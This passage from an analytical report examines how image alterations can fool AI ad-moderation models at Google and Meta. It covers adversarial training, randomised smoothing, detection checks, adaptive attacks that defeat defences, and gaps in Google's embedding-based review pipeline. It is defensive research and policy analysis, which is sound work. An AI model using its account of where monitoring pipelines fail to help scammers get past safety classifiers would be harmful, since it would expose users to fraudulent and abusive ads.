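| A high threshold | The model rated the ad as probably bad, but below the limit for blocking |
| No effective check | Neither a model nor a person examined the part that breaks the rules |

An outsider can investigate the first two causes with some effort, but the last two require the platform's own records, which none of these auditors had. Sometimes more than one cause applies. For example, Meta bans advertisers only at 95% certainty, so a modest alteration to an ad could be enough to avoid a ban.

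The AdLens results fit some of these causes better than others. Cloaking the landing page wouldn't help an advertiser whose creative already contains a fake virus warning. A gap in the written rules might explain some of the ads, but Google's *Unwanted software* policy already treats software as harmful if it promises something it doesn't deliver, and forbids advertisers from tricking the review process. Google's replies to the reports suggest that reviewers applied the rules narrowly, or that the second check was no more thorough than the first.

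Cheap public models could recognise the ads from their words, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the advertisers fooled Google's models. Google could extract the same words, and for most of these ads the violation was in the words, so a sophisticated attack isn't needed to explain why they passed review.

This result means that adversarial patterns aren't needed to explain how the ads passed review, but it doesn't prove that the pictures had none. AdLens relies on extracted text, so a faint pattern in the pixels would hardly affect it, even if the same pattern misled one of Google's image models. A few of the 3,842 ads could contain such a pattern without the researchers noticing.

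How likely is manipulation, then, if all one knows is that a bad ad got through? Let s be the share of bad ads with a manipulated picture, a the approval rate for those ads and b the approval rate for the other bad ads. Among the bad ads that pass, the manipulated share is

s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b).

In a hypothetical example, 1% of bad ads have a manipulated picture, and half of those pass review, compared with 5% of other bad ads. Manipulation raises the approval rate tenfold, but only about 9% of the approved bad ads are manipulated because there are so many more plain ones. Scammers would have to manipulate about one bad ad in eleven for that share to reach half. Nobody outside the platforms knows the real rates, but the searches described in the previous section found no computed alterations.

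Audits like these would probably miss the best attacks. AdLens finds ads that public models classify as deceptive, and a scammer who computed an alteration on public models, as the researchers in Zurich did, would be trying to fool similar models. An ad whose text gave no sign of deception and whose picture misled every model would be among the roughly 109,000 ads in the archive that AdLens didn't flag.

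## Defences tested in experiments

An attacker who computes an alteration on public models exploits a weakness those models share, which is that tiny changes to many pixels add up. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, is meant to remove this weakness. It computes a new attack on the model at every training step, whereas training on known obfuscations uses a fixed list of visible tricks.

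### Training CLIP on attacked images

Adversarial training looks for the model weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, t) ].

Here x is a training image, t is its paired text, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a change δ within the perturbation budget ε. For the outer minimum, training adjusts the model's weights to make that loss as small as possible on average. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large model, so the software approximates it with a few rounds of an attack such as PGD.

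CLIP's loss depends on similarity scores between images and text. Suppose a photo of an e-cigarette has a similarity of 0.30 to the phrase "an e-cigarette" and 0.25 to "a pen". The model divides these scores by a small number, say 0.01, before turning them into probabilities. The correct phrase then gets a probability of 99.3%, and the loss is 0.007. If an attack changes the scores to 0.24 and 0.28, the probability drops to 1.8% and the loss rises to 4.0. Training adjusts the image encoder to reduce the loss on the attacked image. The text encoder doesn't change, so a platform could keep the embeddings of its policy descriptions.

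Early versions of text-guided adversarial training used only an image's label, as in "a photo of a dog", and the models did much better on familiar categories than on new ones. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) had a vision-language model describe each training image in about 50 words. Their attack pushes the image's embedding away from the whole description, and training pulls it back towards the description.

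*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave each label five short descriptions written by a language model. The researchers had found in a test with six kinds of animal that attacks computed against a single phrase always lowered an image's similarity to that phrase, but lowered its similarity to richer descriptions only 65% of the time. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a million captioned web images, similar to CLIP's original training data.

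The table shows average accuracy on 14 to 16 photo collections that the models had not trained on. Unless noted, the attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no manual tuning.

| Study | Budget in training | Ordinary photos | Attacked, 1/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseda and colleagues | 4/255 | 51.6% | not given | 25.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1/255 | 55.3% | 30.1% | 8.7% (PGD only) |
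| Xing and colleagues | 1/255 | 55.8% | 37.7% | 4.0% |

The studies used different versions of CLIP and different photos, so small differences between the rows mean little. The drop from 1/255 to 4/255 is more informative because it shows that a model trained on changes of 1/255 gets little protection against changes four times as large. Even 4/255 is only half of what the Zurich researchers usually allowed in their attacks on commercial models.

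Results also varied widely around the averages, depending on the task. The model that Waseda and colleagues trained still recognised 69% of attacked photos in a collection with ten everyday categories, such as ships and horses. Under attack, its accuracy fell from 40.1% to 5.8% on a collection of car models and from 44.2% to 7.7% on a collection of dishes. Ad policies often depend on such fine distinctions, for instance between a toy gun and a real one.

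Some of the reported gains may also depend on the number of descriptions used per label. Zhang and colleagues found that average accuracy under attack on four collections was 53% with five descriptions, 45% with four and 49% with six. They chose five based on this test and included the same four collections in their main results, which probably makes those results look somewhat better than they should.

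Newer versions continue to improve. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports accuracy under attack about 12% above that of label-based methods at an attack strength of 2/255, and 6.5% above at 4/255. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a mean gain of 6.4% over FARE, a method that trains without any text.

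### What the lost accuracy would cost advertisers

Xing and colleagues also tested the original CLIP for comparison. Adversarial training raised its accuracy on attacked photos from 0.05% to 37.7% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photos from 62.0% to 55.8%.

In these tests, a model chooses among many categories, while ad review often requires only a yes or a no, so the loss in ad review could be smaller or larger. As a rough guide, in the earlier example of a million ads, 1% of which break the rules, the platform already wrongly flagged 9,900 honest ads. If the whole fall of 6.2 points affected honest ads, it would wrongly flag about 61,000 more. It could raise its threshold to avoid this, but would then miss more violations.

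Is that a good trade? If s is the share of photos that somebody has attacked, the two models are equally accurate overall when

62.0 × (1 − s) + 0.05 × s = 55.8 × (1 − s) + 37.7 × s,

which gives an s of about 14%. Attacked ads can't be that common if only 1% of ads break the rules. Even if every one of those ads carried a computed alteration, the hardened model would make about 16 extra mistakes on ordinary ads for each attacked ad it got right. A platform would have to consider an attacked ad far more harmful than an ordinary mistake before it replaced its model.

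A platform could instead run both models and send an ad to a human reviewer when they disagree. But two models whose accuracy differs by 6.2 points must disagree on at least 6.2% of ordinary photos, which would mean about 60,000 extra reviews per million ads. The platform might be able to afford this only for ads from new advertisers.

Hardening an image encoder can also make a VLM worse at reading text in images. Waseda and colleagues put their hardened encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. Accuracy on questions about text in photos fell from 37.3% to 27.0% when the photos were unaltered, and rose from zero to 8.3% when they had been attacked. Many ads consist largely of words, so a platform that hardened its encoder this way would have even more reason to extract the text separately.

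### A guarantee from random noise

A good test result for adversarial training shows only that the tested attacks failed. Randomised smoothing instead gives a mathematical guarantee. The platform makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on each copy and uses the most common result.

For a choice between two verdicts, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no alteration shorter than

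R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and p is the share of noisy copies that get the majority verdict. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The length of an alteration is its Euclidean distance: square the change to every pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.

If the noise has a strength of 0.25 and the model classifies 90% of the noisy copies as violations, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9). Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.32.

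The proof works because a small alteration moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, an alteration of length d reduces the majority's share to Φ(1.28 − d/0.25), where Φ converts standard deviations into a share. At a length of 0.1, at least 81% of the copies are still classified as violations. At 0.32, the share could fall to 50% and the verdict could change.

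A radius of 0.32 is tiny compared with the attacks in the earlier experiments. Changing each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image by 8/255 gives a length of

(8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2,

about 38 times the guaranteed radius. Spread evenly over all the values, a length of 0.32 allows a change of about a fifth of one brightness step, less than an ordinary image file can store.

Even if all of 10,000 noisy copies received the same verdict, the radius would grow only to about 0.83, because the platform could be 99% confident only that at least 99.95% of all possible noisy copies would receive that verdict. Stronger noise extends the radius further but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got 67% ordinary accuracy with a noise strength of 0.25, and could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the photos. With a strength of 1, ordinary accuracy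 fell to 44%, and they could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 3 for only 12%.

An alteration larger than the radius may still fail, because the radius is calculated for the worst model that fits the observed votes. But the guarantee also covers wrong verdicts, so if the model calls 90% of the noisy copies of a scam ad acceptable, smoothing makes that mistake stable against alterations within the radius.

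### Guarantees for a picture and its caption

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to attackers who change both the picture and the text. Separate guarantees for the picture and the text can't simply be combined into a joint one, because an attacker can stay within both limits and still change the model's verdict on the pair.

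The method was tested on LLaVA-Guard with memes that the model classified as unsafe only when picture and text were combined. The average guaranteed radius was 3.99 for changes to the picture alone, and 3.76 if the attacker could also add one token to the end of the text. These averages exclude memes for which no method could guarantee anything.

The larger radius owes a lot to an extremely low threshold. The system flags a meme if the estimated chance of an "unsafe" verdict on a noisy copy is above about one in 22,000. In this case the radius is

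σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(threshold)).

When the noise strength is 1 and half the copies are judged unsafe, a majority rule provides no guarantee, but this threshold gives a radius of 3.9. A platform using it would need to check how many harmless ads crossed the threshold. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing makes the filter less accurate on unaltered content.

The guarantee for text is also weak when an attacker can replace words anywhere, which is the more relevant case for advertisers because they write their own text. On average, it then covered only a third of a token, compared with about three when tokens were added at the end, because changing one or two words is often enough to alter a meme's meaning.

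Smoothing is also slow. One meme took about 156 seconds on a high-end graphics processor for the picture alone, and about 500 seconds for picture and text. At 156 seconds each, a million ads would take one such processor five years. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantees to models that answer in words, and found that 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies were enough with little loss. If the same reduction applied here, the million ads would take between two and 18 days.

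Product search relies on embeddings rather than classification decisions, so a defence should keep the embedding roughly unchanged under attack. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) provides guarantees for embeddings and tests them on CLIP and two similar models.

### Cross-checking the answer

A platform can also try to detect attacks without changing its model. One method is to ask the model about an image, resize or compress the image, and ask again. An attacker's computed patterns depend on fine detail, which resizing or compression can disrupt, so a large change in the answer may indicate an attack.

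Results from the attack on guard models by Shi and colleagues suggest how many attacks a platform could catch by comparing the verdicts on an image before and after altering it. Averaging neighbouring pixels lowered the success rate from 78.4% to 61.4%, so it must have changed the verdict in at least 22% of the successful attacks. For compression, the share was at least 9%. Comparing scores as well as verdicts might catch more. The researchers did not measure how often the verdict on an ordinary photo changes, which a platform would need to know to predict its false alarms.

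Software can also extract the words in an ad and check whether they fit the model's description of the picture. Models could still read the text in news screenshots after the Zurich attack, which suggests that this check could work. But the experiment didn't measure how often a mismatch between words and picture reveals an attack, and the check can't be used on images without text, such as a plain photo of a watch.

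Using several models is a good defence if they differ enough. Altered photos rarely transferred between the guards that Shi and colleagues tested, but images that the Zurich researchers computed on several CLIP encoders at once got past both commercial nudity detectors. Buying a second product adds little protection if it has the same weaknesses as the first, and vendors rarely publish how their products are built.

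A platform cannot identify the more robust model from ordinary test scores. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision with PGD. Llama was less accurate on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack.

A second model also adds its own false alarms. If two models each wrongly flag 1% of honest ads and the platform reviews every ad that either one flags, it will review up to 2% of honest ads.

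Attackers who experiment on the platform itself upload many nearly identical images. The platform can detect these by reducing each image to a coarse pattern of light and dark areas and comparing the patterns. This should work better than comparing embeddings alone, because the attack deliberately shifts the embedding, while a change of 8/255 hardly affects the pattern.

The evidence for this check is indirect. JD.com's image search returned results for all 200 uploads in the attack on it, so it either didn't check for such a series or didn't act on it. On an ad platform, many honest advertisers also upload series of similar images, so near-copies are suspicious mainly when they follow a rejection or come from supposedly unrelated accounts. A transfer attack might need only one upload, which would leave no series to detect.

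### When the attacker knows about the defence

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. If a platform compresses images, the attacker includes the compression in the calculation and searches for a pattern that survives it. If the platform uses several models, the attacker targets all of them at once. Shi and colleagues did not adapt their attack to image processing, so the modest protection they measured is probably more than a platform would get against a determined attacker.

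Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that stronger attacks had broken most of the defences proposed without a proof. Many of these defences had looked strong because they interfered with the usual attack, PGD, which follows the slope of the loss. If a defence flattens or scrambles that slope, PGD may miss a damaging alteration that is close by. An adaptive attacker replaces the part of the calculation that disrupts the slope, or uses a search method that doesn't need it. Facebook's researchers encountered the same problem when they attacked hateful-meme classifiers.

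More recent defences can fail in a similar way. Xing and colleagues retested TGA-ZSR, a form of adversarial training that uses text to guide which parts of an image the model relies on. With a budget of 1/255, it scored 37.9% under PGD, the best result of the existing methods they compared. It scored 0.07% under AutoAttack with the same budget, even though AutoAttack runs the same procedure on every model rather than adapting to each defence.

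Other groups got different results for TGA-ZSR. Zhang and colleagues, who trained it on a smaller collection, measured 28.9% under AutoAttack at 1/255. At 4/255, Waseda and colleagues measured 10.3% under AutoAttack but only 0.16% under the CW attack. They also found that attacks became much stronger when the software calculated with more decimal places. Small choices in a test can therefore decide whether a defence seems to work. Zhang and colleagues' own method builds on TGA-ZSR's training loss, so another group should test their 30.1% result, preferably with an attack designed for that method.

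Randomised smoothing is proven to withstand every possible attack within its guaranteed radius. Delattre and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on 20 memes, and it did not break the guarantee.

### Raising the cost instead

Most of these tests give the attacker the model's weights, which an advertiser doesn't have. A platform could therefore argue that its defence only has to make attacks too slow and expensive to be worthwhile. Suppose review takes a day and a scammer tries one altered image at a time. Reducing the share of images that pass from one in two to one in twenty would raise the average wait for an approval from two days to 20. Even an imperfect defence could therefore ruin a scam that depends on a current news story or on a website that will soon be blocked.

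Simple measures, such as changing how the software resizes images or varying which model checks an ad, are worth using because an attacker who can't see the change has to discover it through rejections. Under strict account rules, each rejection counts heavily against the account. However, a scammer with 20 accounts can try 20 images on the same day, so the delay depends on how well the platform can link those accounts.

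Defences still need realistic tests. If free software can defeat a defence without any tuning, the defence creates almost no extra work for an attacker who has the model or a close copy. A platform would need to measure how many attempts and how much time an informed attacker needs with and without the defence. A single accuracy figure doesn't measure either.

Reusing a successful image also lowers an attacker's costs. An attacker might spend weeks on an alteration and then sell it to other advertisers, much as promoters on Tieba seem to have copied each other's disguised pictures. To prevent this, the platform has to remove the copies soon after it discovers the first one. It only needs to recognise the same picture, not understand how the alteration worked.

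## What platforms report about their own ad review

When Google's ad review labels an image as breaking the rules, it applies the same label to nearly identical images, so an advertiser gains little by uploading a rejected image again. Spreading the label this way is the last step in the design that Luo and colleagues published for image ads. The earlier steps compare embeddings of images and text, which transfer attacks on CLIP are also designed to shift.

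### Finding tobacco ads with descriptions

Suppose Google wants to find tobacco ads. A policy expert gives a language model the policy and asks for descriptions of pictures that would violate it. The expert adds more descriptions from experience, and the model can also caption ads that reviewers have already rejected. The finished list might contain "a lit cigarette in an ashtray". It also includes descriptions of things the policy doesn't cover, perhaps "steam rising from a cup of tea".

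For each description, the expert looks at the existing images that match it best and decides whether the description belongs under the policy. Google then tests the descriptions on ads with known verdicts. If a tobacco description keeps matching permitted images, Google deletes it.

When a new ad arrives, the software compares the image's embedding with those of all the descriptions. It flags the ad automatically if the image matches more forbidden descriptions than permitted ones by a set margin, and treats the ad as compliant if the reverse is true. If the image matches some descriptions but neither kind leads by that margin, a specially trained language model examines it. If the model's result is also inconclusive, a person decides.

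Google compared this method with an older classifier on tobacco images. Human reviewers confirmed 90.8% of the ads that the new method flagged and 89.1% of those that the older classifier flagged. The two differed more in how many violations they found. Out of every 1,000 that at least one of them caught, the new method caught 634 and the older classifier caught 482, so both caught about 116. Together they found more than twice as many tobacco violations as the older classifier alone. Luo and colleagues report that the method removed millions of ads.

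The 1,000 violations found by at least one model exclude those that both missed, but the small overlap gives a rough estimate of their number. The older classifier caught 116 of the 634 violations that the new method found, or about 18%. If it also caught 18% of all tobacco violations, its 482 detections imply a total of about 2,600, of which both models missed about 1,600. This estimate assumes that the models detected violations independently. The true total is higher if both tend to catch the same easy images, and lower if Google designed the new method to target the older one's weaknesses. Other checks may also have stopped some of the missed ads.

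### What a shifted embedding could do

An attacker who moves an image's embedding changes which descriptions it matches. For example, if an image matches seven forbidden descriptions and two permitted ones, and an automatic decision requires a margin of three, Google's software rejects the ad. If an alteration removes two of the forbidden matches and adds a permitted one, the count is five to three, and the ad goes to the language model. Automatic approval would take a larger shift, because permitted matches would have to outnumber forbidden ones by the required margin. The paper mentions no further check for images that match none of the descriptions.

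No published test shows that a transfer attack defeats this system. Luo and colleagues don't name the embedding model, and the earlier results are too mixed to give much guidance. Altered photos fooled both commercial nudity detectors but rarely transferred between guard models.

An altered image might also never reach the language model. In the pipeline that Qiao and colleagues described in early 2024, Google collected 400 million ad images over 30 days and had a language model review about 400,000 of them, or one in 1,000. Software chose these based on their similarity to known violations, the scores of simpler models and the account's record. The pipeline then applied the language model's verdict on each image to similar images, which doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. It helped remove more than 15% of the image ad impressions that violated the policy on sexual content.

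A picture whose embedding no longer resembles a known violation is less likely to be among the 400,000, although an account with past violations can still draw attention to it. Because verdicts are copied, if the language model wrongly clears the one ad it reviews from a group, the rest of the group is cleared too. Google considered it impractical in 2024 to run such models on every image ad, but it may review a far larger share now.

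### Catching a new scam within days

A platform also needs to recognise scams that emerged after it trained its models. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster way to do this. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for relevant material and adds it to a language model's prompt before the model answers.

Ads for a nonexistent national gun permit ran on Meta's platforms. Once a reviewer had recognised one, a system of this kind could store it with an explanation that no such permit exists. When another ad for the permit arrived, the search would find the stored example, and the language model would receive the explanation together with the new ad. The model wouldn't need retraining or prior training on American gun law.

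Li and colleagues report that Google can enforce a new pattern in "O(1) days". This presumably means a few days, since in computer science the notation describes a quantity that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. They also report that the method is better than earlier models at both remembering known violations and recognising new versions of them, but their abstract gives no figures for either.

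Even a few days' difference in a platform's response time affects how much a scammer earns. Suppose, using invented figures, that a scam earns $2,000 a day. If the platform needs 30 days to retrain a classifier, the scammer makes $60,000 in that time. If the platform responds in three days, the scammer makes $6,000, which may not pay for weeks of work on an adversarial image. But the platform can start responding only after somebody notices the first ad. If its search compares embeddings, altering the image could also keep it from finding the stored example, at least when the ad's text doesn't reveal the scam.

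### What Google's 99% counts

In its *2025 Ads Safety Report*, Google says it blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads that year, including 602 million that broke the rules most closely associated with scams. It also suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, 4 million of them for scam-related activity. That is about 150 scam ads for each account suspended for scam-related activity, although some of the ads may have come from accounts that Google didn't suspend.

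The report also gives a figure of over 99%, worded in two ways. Google first writes that of the 8.3 billion ads it blocked or removed, it stopped over 99% before anyone saw them. Elsewhere, it says it blocked over 99% of "policy-violating ads" before they ran, which sounds like a share of all the bad ads submitted, a total Google cannot count. Courington (2026), in *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams*, repeated this broader claim for Google on 2 December.

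Let B be the number of violating ads that Google stops before display, R the number it removes later and M the number it never detects. Google's figure is

B / (B + R),

while the share of all violating ads that it stops in time is

B / (B + R + M).

Google detected 8.3 billion violating ads and reports stopping 99% of them before they ran, so it caught about 83 million after they had started running. The 99% figure leaves out violating ads that Google never detected. If there were one billion of those, Google would have stopped 88% of all violating ads before they ran. If there were 8.3 billion, it would have stopped just under half. The published figure would be 99% in both cases. An adversarial image that evades review and is never reported doesn't change the figure, but finding more violating ads after they had started running would lower it.

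The percentage is also a share of ads, not of advertisers. Suppose every scammer submits 100 versions of an ad, and Google blocks 99 of them and removes the last after it has run for a day. Google has stopped 99% of the ads before they ran, even though every scammer has reached the public.

A platform can estimate M by having people check a random sample of approved ads. *RAVEN* (2025), a system for reviewing video ads, randomly checks published ads to find violations the model missed and to spot new kinds of violations early. Its developers use the model's mistakes as training material.

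A random sample of 10,000 displayed ads would be enough for a fairly precise estimate. In the earlier example of a million ads, the classifier caught 9,500 violations, missed 500 and left 980,600 ads on display. A sample of 10,000 of these would contain about five violations. If reviewers found five, the platform could estimate that it catches 95% of bad ads, with a margin of error from about 89% to 98%. People should do the checking, because an image that fooled the first model might also fool a similar one. Google may already do this internally, but its 2025 report contains no estimate of what it missed.

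The breakdown by type of violation doesn't help much in measuring evasion either. The largest category, "abusing the ad network" (1.29 billion ads), includes violations of Google's rules against tricking ad review, but the report doesn't separate altered images from cloaking or from banned advertisers who return. The listed categories total about 5.3 billion ads, and one ad can count in several, so at least three billion of the blocked ads must have broken unlisted rules.

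Comparisons between years are also difficult. The 8.3 billion ads Google blocked are up from 5.1 billion in 2024, according to PPC Land. But the number of ads Google restricted, for example by limiting where they could appear, fell from 9.1 billion to 4.8 billion, so the total fell from 14.2 billion to 13.1 billion. PPC Land suspects that Google now blocks some ads it used to restrict, although Google hasn't confirmed this.

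### Fewer wrongful suspensions

Google also reports that it cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by 80%. Part of the drop could come from suspending fewer accounts, since total suspensions fell by 36%, from 39.2 million in 2024 to 24.9 million in 2025. If the 80% figure covers the same two years, the share of suspensions that were wrong fell by about two thirds. Google doesn't publish that share or explain how it decides that a suspension was a mistake, so its count might leave out honest advertisers who gave up without appealing.

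An attack that gets a rival shop wrongly blocked does much less harm if a person corrects the mistake the next day than if the block lasts through the Christmas season. PPC Land reports that by November 2025 Google resolved 99% of advertisers' appeals within 24 hours, where they had previously taken days or weeks. That figure measures only speed, however, and a quick decision helps the shop only if it is correct.

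### Checks that don't depend on the picture

An altered image can mislead only the checks that use the image. Google and Meta describe several checks that don't rely on the image, which make different kinds of evasion harder.

| Check | Evasion that it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Advertiser verification | Opening a new account after a ban |
| Account and payment signals | Spreading similar ads over many accounts |
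| Landing-page checks | Hiding the violation behind a harmless ad |
| User reports | Tricks that fool software but leave the scam visible to people |
| Human review | Alterations that affect only a model, and claims that need context |

Verification links an account to an identity, so a suspended advertiser can't return with just a new email address. By the end of 2024, Google's programme covered more than 200 countries and territories, and on average over 90% of the ads people saw came from verified advertisers, according to PPC Land. In Australia the share was 98% in 2025, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*. Like Meta's target for verified revenue, these figures don't show how many advertisers remain unverified. Verified advertisers can still run scams, but they risk losing an identity that is harder to replace than an account.

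Google's models also use an account's age, its behaviour and the pattern of its campaigns. *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report* (Rodriguez, 2025) adds that Google looks for signs of fraud, such as illegitimate payment information, while an advertiser is still setting up the account. PPC Land illustrates the advantage of such signals with a bank and an impostor whose ads have nearly the same wording, but whose payment history, domain age and other account activity differ. Meta uses its own estimates of fraud risk to charge suspected scammers more.

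Changing an image's pixels does not affect these signals. In the earlier example of a simple model, an attack lowered an ad's log-odds of a violation from 2.5 to −2.2, or from 92% to about 10%. Suppose the account also shows a pattern 20 times as common among scammers as among honest advertisers. If this evidence is independent of the picture, it adds about 3 to the log-odds, bringing the altered ad to 0.8, or an estimated 69% chance of a violation. A platform that requires 95% to reject an ad would still let it run, but one that sends every ad above 50% to a human reviewer would not.

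Landing-page checks catch ads that are harmless themselves but link to harmful pages. Advertisers try to evade these checks by cloaking, which means showing reviewers a different page from the one visitors see. Google forbids this, for example when reviewers see a page selling clothing but visitors see one selling guns. It also forbids pop-ups that keep its software from reading most of a page. When Google investigates, it may consult third-party sources as well as the ad, website and account, which could help when an advertiser is cloaking.

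User reports come from people who saw the ad as it ran, and whose judgment doesn't depend on how a model would classify it. Google says Gemini helped its teams act on more than four times as many reports in 2025 as in 2024. The figure covers reports that led to action, so it doesn't show how many valid ones Google rejected. In the AdLens test, Google rejected most of the researchers' reports.

Human review is the most direct defense against a faint pixel pattern, because the pattern isn't meant to affect people, but the ad has to reach a reviewer first. In the design by Luo and colleagues, people review images the language model is unsure about, so a strong attack can avoid this review by making the model confident in the wrong answer. Random checks and user reports can still bring such an ad to a reviewer.

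### What the rules forbid

Google's *Evasive ad content* policy bans "manipulation of text, image, videos, domain, or subdomains" to get past detection. This wording covers both faint computed patterns and visible blurring. If an advertiser breaks the rule, Google sends a warning at least seven days before suspending the account.

Google applies a much stricter rule to some altered images. Its *Circumventing systems* policy, which shares its name with Meta's rule, prohibits "techniques in text, images or videos to obfuscate sexually explicit content". Google treats violations as egregious, suspends the advertiser without warning and normally never lets them return. The policy also prohibits making variations of a disapproved ad to evade enforcement, so a scammer who tries 20 versions of one picture risks a permanent ban even if none contains an adversarial pattern.

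Honest advertisers also edit and resubmit rejected ads, as Google instructs them to, and the system reviews each ad again once they save it. Evaders differ in that their edits hide the violation instead of removing it, but a platform often has to guess which an edit does. For example, a florist who brightens a photo after a mistaken rejection may look much like someone testing a filter.

Meta tells advertisers they can't "obscure images in ads to circumvent our review process", and also forbids using odd characters to disguise words. "Obscure" suggests a visible change, but Meta's general ban on tactics for evading ad review would cover invisible ones too. Its *Evading Enforcement* policy prohibits running the same or similar violating ads from several accounts or pages.

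These rules let a platform punish an attempt without deciding whether it worked, and they increase the penalty for getting caught. They don't help the platform notice an altered image. They also aren't evidence that advertisers use computed patterns, since Google and Meta could have written them with only stickers and blurring in mind.

### Meta's search for its own weaknesses

In July 2026, after news reports about Instagram ads in India connected with the sexual exploitation of children, Meta published *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026). It said its systems had disabled several of the ads before anyone alerted it, but conceded that its review "may not catch every violation". In September the Tech Transparency Project reported more than 300 ads on Facebook and Instagram that contained suspected AI-generated child abuse material. The ads had reached over 29,000 people,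 according to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026).

Meta described new safeguards in October, including its language model for catching ads that seem harmless but lead to illegal material. Baller Alert's *Child Safety Tools* reports that Meta's systems now examine both the ad and its destination. When Meta finds a destination that breaks its rules, it can block the link, reject every ad that contains it and act against the accounts behind them. Google did not follow up in this way when it handled the TamperedChef ads.

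Meta runs further AI scans for material that its earlier systems missed, and has improved its detection of people who return after a ban. It also uses software that recognises copies of known abuse images. This software is reliable for close copies but can't recognise new material, so Meta uses models that look for new patterns as well.

The announcement also covers what Meta calls a "red-teaming AI agent", software that probes the company's own defences for weaknesses before offenders find them. Unlike outside researchers, an internal tester can try many variations without losing an account, and the company can check each result against the model's actual scores. It could also rerun old attacks after every update to check that repaired weaknesses haven't come back.

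Meta's other figures have the same limitation as Google's 99%. In the first half of 2026, Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content and found more than 97% of them before users reported them. Free Press Journal's *Meta Unveils New AI Tools To Combat Child Sexual Exploitation Online* puts the share for India at over 98% of 5.3 million pieces. Baller Alert points out that such figures measure what Meta's systems found, and that Meta's announcement of its new tools doesn't establish how much they will reduce abuse.

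The 300 ads are a small sample that Meta didn't choose. Meta had removed about half of them by 1 September, before the Tech Transparency Project alerted it. That share isn't directly comparable to the 97%, because every ad in the sample had already passed the first review, while the 97% covers all kinds of content, including ordinary posts. The sample suggests that Meta's later checks found about half of such ads before outsiders did.

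### Who publishes tests against attacks

Researchers at three companies have published tests of how well models handle evasion: Google's benchmark of obfuscated photos, Meta's attacks on hateful-meme models and Alibaba's EVADE-Bench. None measured how often altered ads get through the company's actual review.

In Google's reports on its working system, Luo and colleagues measured precision and relative recall on tobacco ads, and Qiao and colleagues compared their pipeline with an older model. Neither paper includes a test on images altered to mislead the system, and neither does the 2025 safety report. Meta's red-teaming agent should produce such results, but Baller Alert's account gives no success rates.

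Platforms have good reason to keep the details of successful attacks private, but publishing only the success rate would reveal much less. If Meta disclosed that its testers got 12 of 200 altered ads approved in one quarter and 3 of 200 in the next, scammers would learn very little about how to evade review, and regulators could see whether the defences were improving.
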